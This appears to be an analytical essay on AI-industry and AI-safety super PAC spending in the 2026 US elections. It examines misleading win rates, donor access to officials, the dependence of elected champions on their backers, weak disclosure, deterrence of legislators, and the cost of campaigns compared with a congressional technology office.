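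Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the network also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future, another pro-AI group, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

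The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is less impressive than it looks. Gage describes it as "11 for 11", but both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets between them. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, a Democrat. His defeat is the most interesting of the ten because the national swing can't easily explain it, but it is only one race.

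A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed a Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Public First's attempt to build support in both parties mostly failed in November, which is a problem for anyone who wants a frontier AI bill to get 60 votes in the Senate.

Some champions cost much less to support than Bores or Wiener. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's broad AI law as a state legislator, unseated a Republican congressman with about $1.6 million of help from AI groups. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) breaks this down into $977,000 for Rutinel in the primary and $600,000 against the incumbent afterwards. The swing to the Democrats probably contributed a good deal to his win.

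Technology money did better in California's legislative races than in Congress. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reported that technology-funded super PACs mostly won there, by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. But in a contested race north of San Francisco, Jackie Elward, a union-backed city council member, won an Assembly seat even though two Silicon Valley billionaires had funded nearly $4 million of support for her opponent, another Democrat. Industry groups won in safe seats at both levels and often lost in contested ones, so the contrast with Congress may have more to do with the kind of seat than with Sacramento.

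The state results may still matter more for AI law, since California already has a frontier AI statute and Congress hasn't passed one. A group that wants to weaken that statute needs allies among the state's 120 legislators, most of whom get far less press coverage than a member of Congress.

### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC count reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But many of them would have won anyway. In two Texas primaries, the network's Republican arm spent about $1.26 million on candidates whose races "were never close", according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

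To judge a group's effect on elections, one has to know how many of its candidates would have won without it:

> expected wins without help = sum of each candidate's chance of winning without help

Suppose one group backs 18 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and two who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect 17.1 + 1 = 18.1 wins out of 20, a success rate of about 90%. Another group backs 20 candidates in even races and raises each one's chance from 50% to 60%. It can expect only 12 wins, but two of those would be due to its money.

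Real figures show a similar pattern. In *Election results*, White looked at spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in earlier primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of their dollars went to the winning side, because they spent most heavily where they might lose. They did worse in November, when the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Cryptocurrency accounts for most of these totals, including more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race.

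November's poor results don't prove that AI money was useless, either. In a year with a large swing to one party, a group that mostly backed the other party's candidates in close races would lose most of those races even if its advertisements had helped. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with forecasts made before the spending began, adjusted for the national swing. That test would still miss the money's effect on what winners do in office, which may be the main reason to support a candidate who is going to win anyway.

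### What a donor gets afterwards

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members, who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose whether each request described these members as local campaign donors or only as local constituents.

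Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told that the visitors were donors. All the visitors were donors, and the offices told this were chosen at random, so the difference must come from the mention of donations rather than from keen donors pushing harder for meetings.

The experiment measured access and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes or the text of any bill. Its donors were also ordinary supporters. A super PAC gives nothing directly to a candidate, so its effect might be weaker, though a member will probably remember who spent $3 million on their election. Access may matter more than usual on AI, because few members can check a technical claim themselves and they may rely heavily on the people they have time to meet. Even when a candidate is certain to win, the money may help decide whose engineer explains a bill's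 audit clause to them.

### Three kinds of backer

Donors who oppose strict regulation want champions too. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, as saying that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Most of these candidates presumably agreed with it already, much as the subsidy theory predicts for lobbying. The dependence shows up later, if a member who generally accepts light rules learns that a particular loophole is dangerous. Closing it could turn a supporter with more than $20 million in the bank into an opponent. The network denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants a national framework.

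AI companies that favour regulation put their champions in a subtler position. A member whom Public First helped to elect may have to judge a revised version of Anthropic's own draft bill in 2027. The member's general support for regulation does not protect against a weak clause in that draft, because the company supports regulation too.

Competition between donors helps only where the donors disagree. Leading the Future will attack rules that Anthropic likes, but both camps have backers who would benefit from rules that place little burden on developers. Public First's stated position differs at least a little from Anthropic's leaked draft. According to Janssen, Public First opposes overriding state laws until federal standards are strong enough on their own, and critics thought the draft fell well short of that. Wiener has a further reason to resist a weak federal law, since it could displace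 the state law he wrote.

Philanthropists and other donors who fear an AI catastrophe form a third group. US law bars charitable foundations from campaigning for candidates, so these donors give as individuals or through other kinds of organisation. Their motives can be hard to separate from a company's. Larsen supports AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. Dream NYC drew on staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, some of whom presumably own shares in an AI company.

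Even donors with no financial stake can limit what a champion does in office. Suppose a member elected with their money concludes, after talking to engineers, that a threshold should be higher or that job losses deserve the time planned for a testing bill. If most of the member's outside support comes from a few hundred people who disagree, the member could lose nearly all of it over one honest change of mind. A candidate backed by unions, local businesses and small donors depends less on any one group.

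Nobody can yet say how strong these dependences are, because the members elected in November don't take office until January and have no voting records in Congress. A useful early check would be to find issues where a donor's published position differs from what a member said before receiving the money, and see which one the member follows.

### What voters can see, and whom they can remove

Voters can protect themselves against a member who serves a donor by finding out who paid for the campaign and voting the member out. They don't have quite the same protections against a fellow or a committee aide.

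Disclosure worked reasonably well for Leading the Future's largest donors, but it has gaps. A super PAC has to name its donors, but if a donor is a nonprofit, the original source of the money may stay hidden. The committees' names also reveal little about who funds them. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that AI-linked groups had spent more than $2.8 million on Texas candidates under generic names such as Defending Our Values PAC. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group has complained that this broke disclosure rules. The last reports on general election spending were not due until 3 December, a month after the vote.

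Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two main networks' advertisements in nearly 50 races largely avoided the subject of AI. A voter who saw one could reasonably have thought it came from people who cared about jobs or immigration.

The San Francisco race shows both the value and the limits of voters' power to remove a member. Chan told voters about the AI money and the local press covered it at length, but voters elected Wiener anyway. Perhaps they trusted his record, or perhaps $18 million drowned out the objection. In North Bay's Assembly race, the money became the main issue and the candidate it targeted won. A member in a safe seat faces this kind of scrutiny only if a serious rival from the same party runs, and running is harder if the member's donors can spend millions in reply.

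Elections are a better check on a champion's loyalties than on the details of a bill. Voters can punish a member for taking money from an AI company, but few will ever learn that the member accepted a weak definition of "affiliate".

### Members whom nobody attacked

The spending against Bores may have been meant to warn other legislators. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with his campaign, told Janssen that the industry wanted "to send a message to any member of Congress" about the consequences of regulating it. If so, Lasher's similar views on AI safety didn't matter much, because other legislators would still see what happened to a legislator who had written a law regulating the industry.

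The risk that a member will be targeted for writing serious AI bills falls as more members write them. Leading the Future raised over $100 million, enough for about twelve campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. It could target 60% of the members writing such bills if there were 20 of them, but only 10% if there were 120. This is a good argument for acting in groups such as the House AI safety caucus.

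There is little sign that members were scared off. Obernolte, Trahan and their colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and the caucus began with 29 members. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that candidates who supported AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Merchant (2026) reported in *A generative election* that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But attacking a data centre is popular and carries little political risk, so these advertisements don't show that the same candidates would publicly support an audit requirement.

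Deterrence is also hard to observe because it consists of bills that nobody introduced. Researchers could look for it by comparing members before and after the June primary. If members with a difficult primary ahead started sponsoring fewer frontier AI bills than similar members in secure positions, fear of the super PACs would be a plausible reason. The November results may have weakened the effect. White argues that these groups' power in Congress depends largely on fear, and that members now have less reason to be afraid. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

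### One primary against a technology office

The sums in this table differ in kind as well as size.

| What the money pays for | Amount | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both networks' spending on the Bores primary | $21.3 million | Once |
| All spending behind Wiener | At least $18 million | Once per contested election |
| Public First's share of the Bores primary | About $13 million | Once |
| The proposed congressional technology office | $6 million | Every year |
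| One Horizon fellow | Up to $134,000 | Every year |

The two networks spent enough on one primary to run the technology office for about three and a half years. The money spent for Bores alone would have covered the office for a little over two years, or almost 100 fellows for one year. Over four years, though, the office would cost $24 million, more than the two networks together spent on the primary, and a fifth year would cost another $6 million.

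A successful campaign can also have benefits that last for years. The average House member has served more than eight years, and incumbents in safe seats don't usually need $18 million to keep them. A new member gets a publicly funded office budget, part of which can pay for AI staff. If Bores had won and served eight years, the $13 million would have been about $1.6 million for each year with a technically trained champion in office.

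That calculation leaves out the risk of losing. A better measure is the cost of each additional champion:

> cost per additional champion = money spent ÷ rise in the chance of winning

If $13 million raised a candidate's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, the cost per additional expected win would be $13 million ÷ 0.2, or $65 million. If $1.6 million raised another candidate's chance by 10 percentage points, the cost would be $16 million. These percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones, but they suggest that a donor would usually do better to help promising candidates early and cheaply than to join an expensive race, and better still to find them before the other side decides to attack.

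Donors can pay for fellows or campaigns directly, but Congress would have to create the technology office and fund it every year. The office's predecessor closed when a new majority stopped its funding, so the $6 million also depends on members who will defend it.
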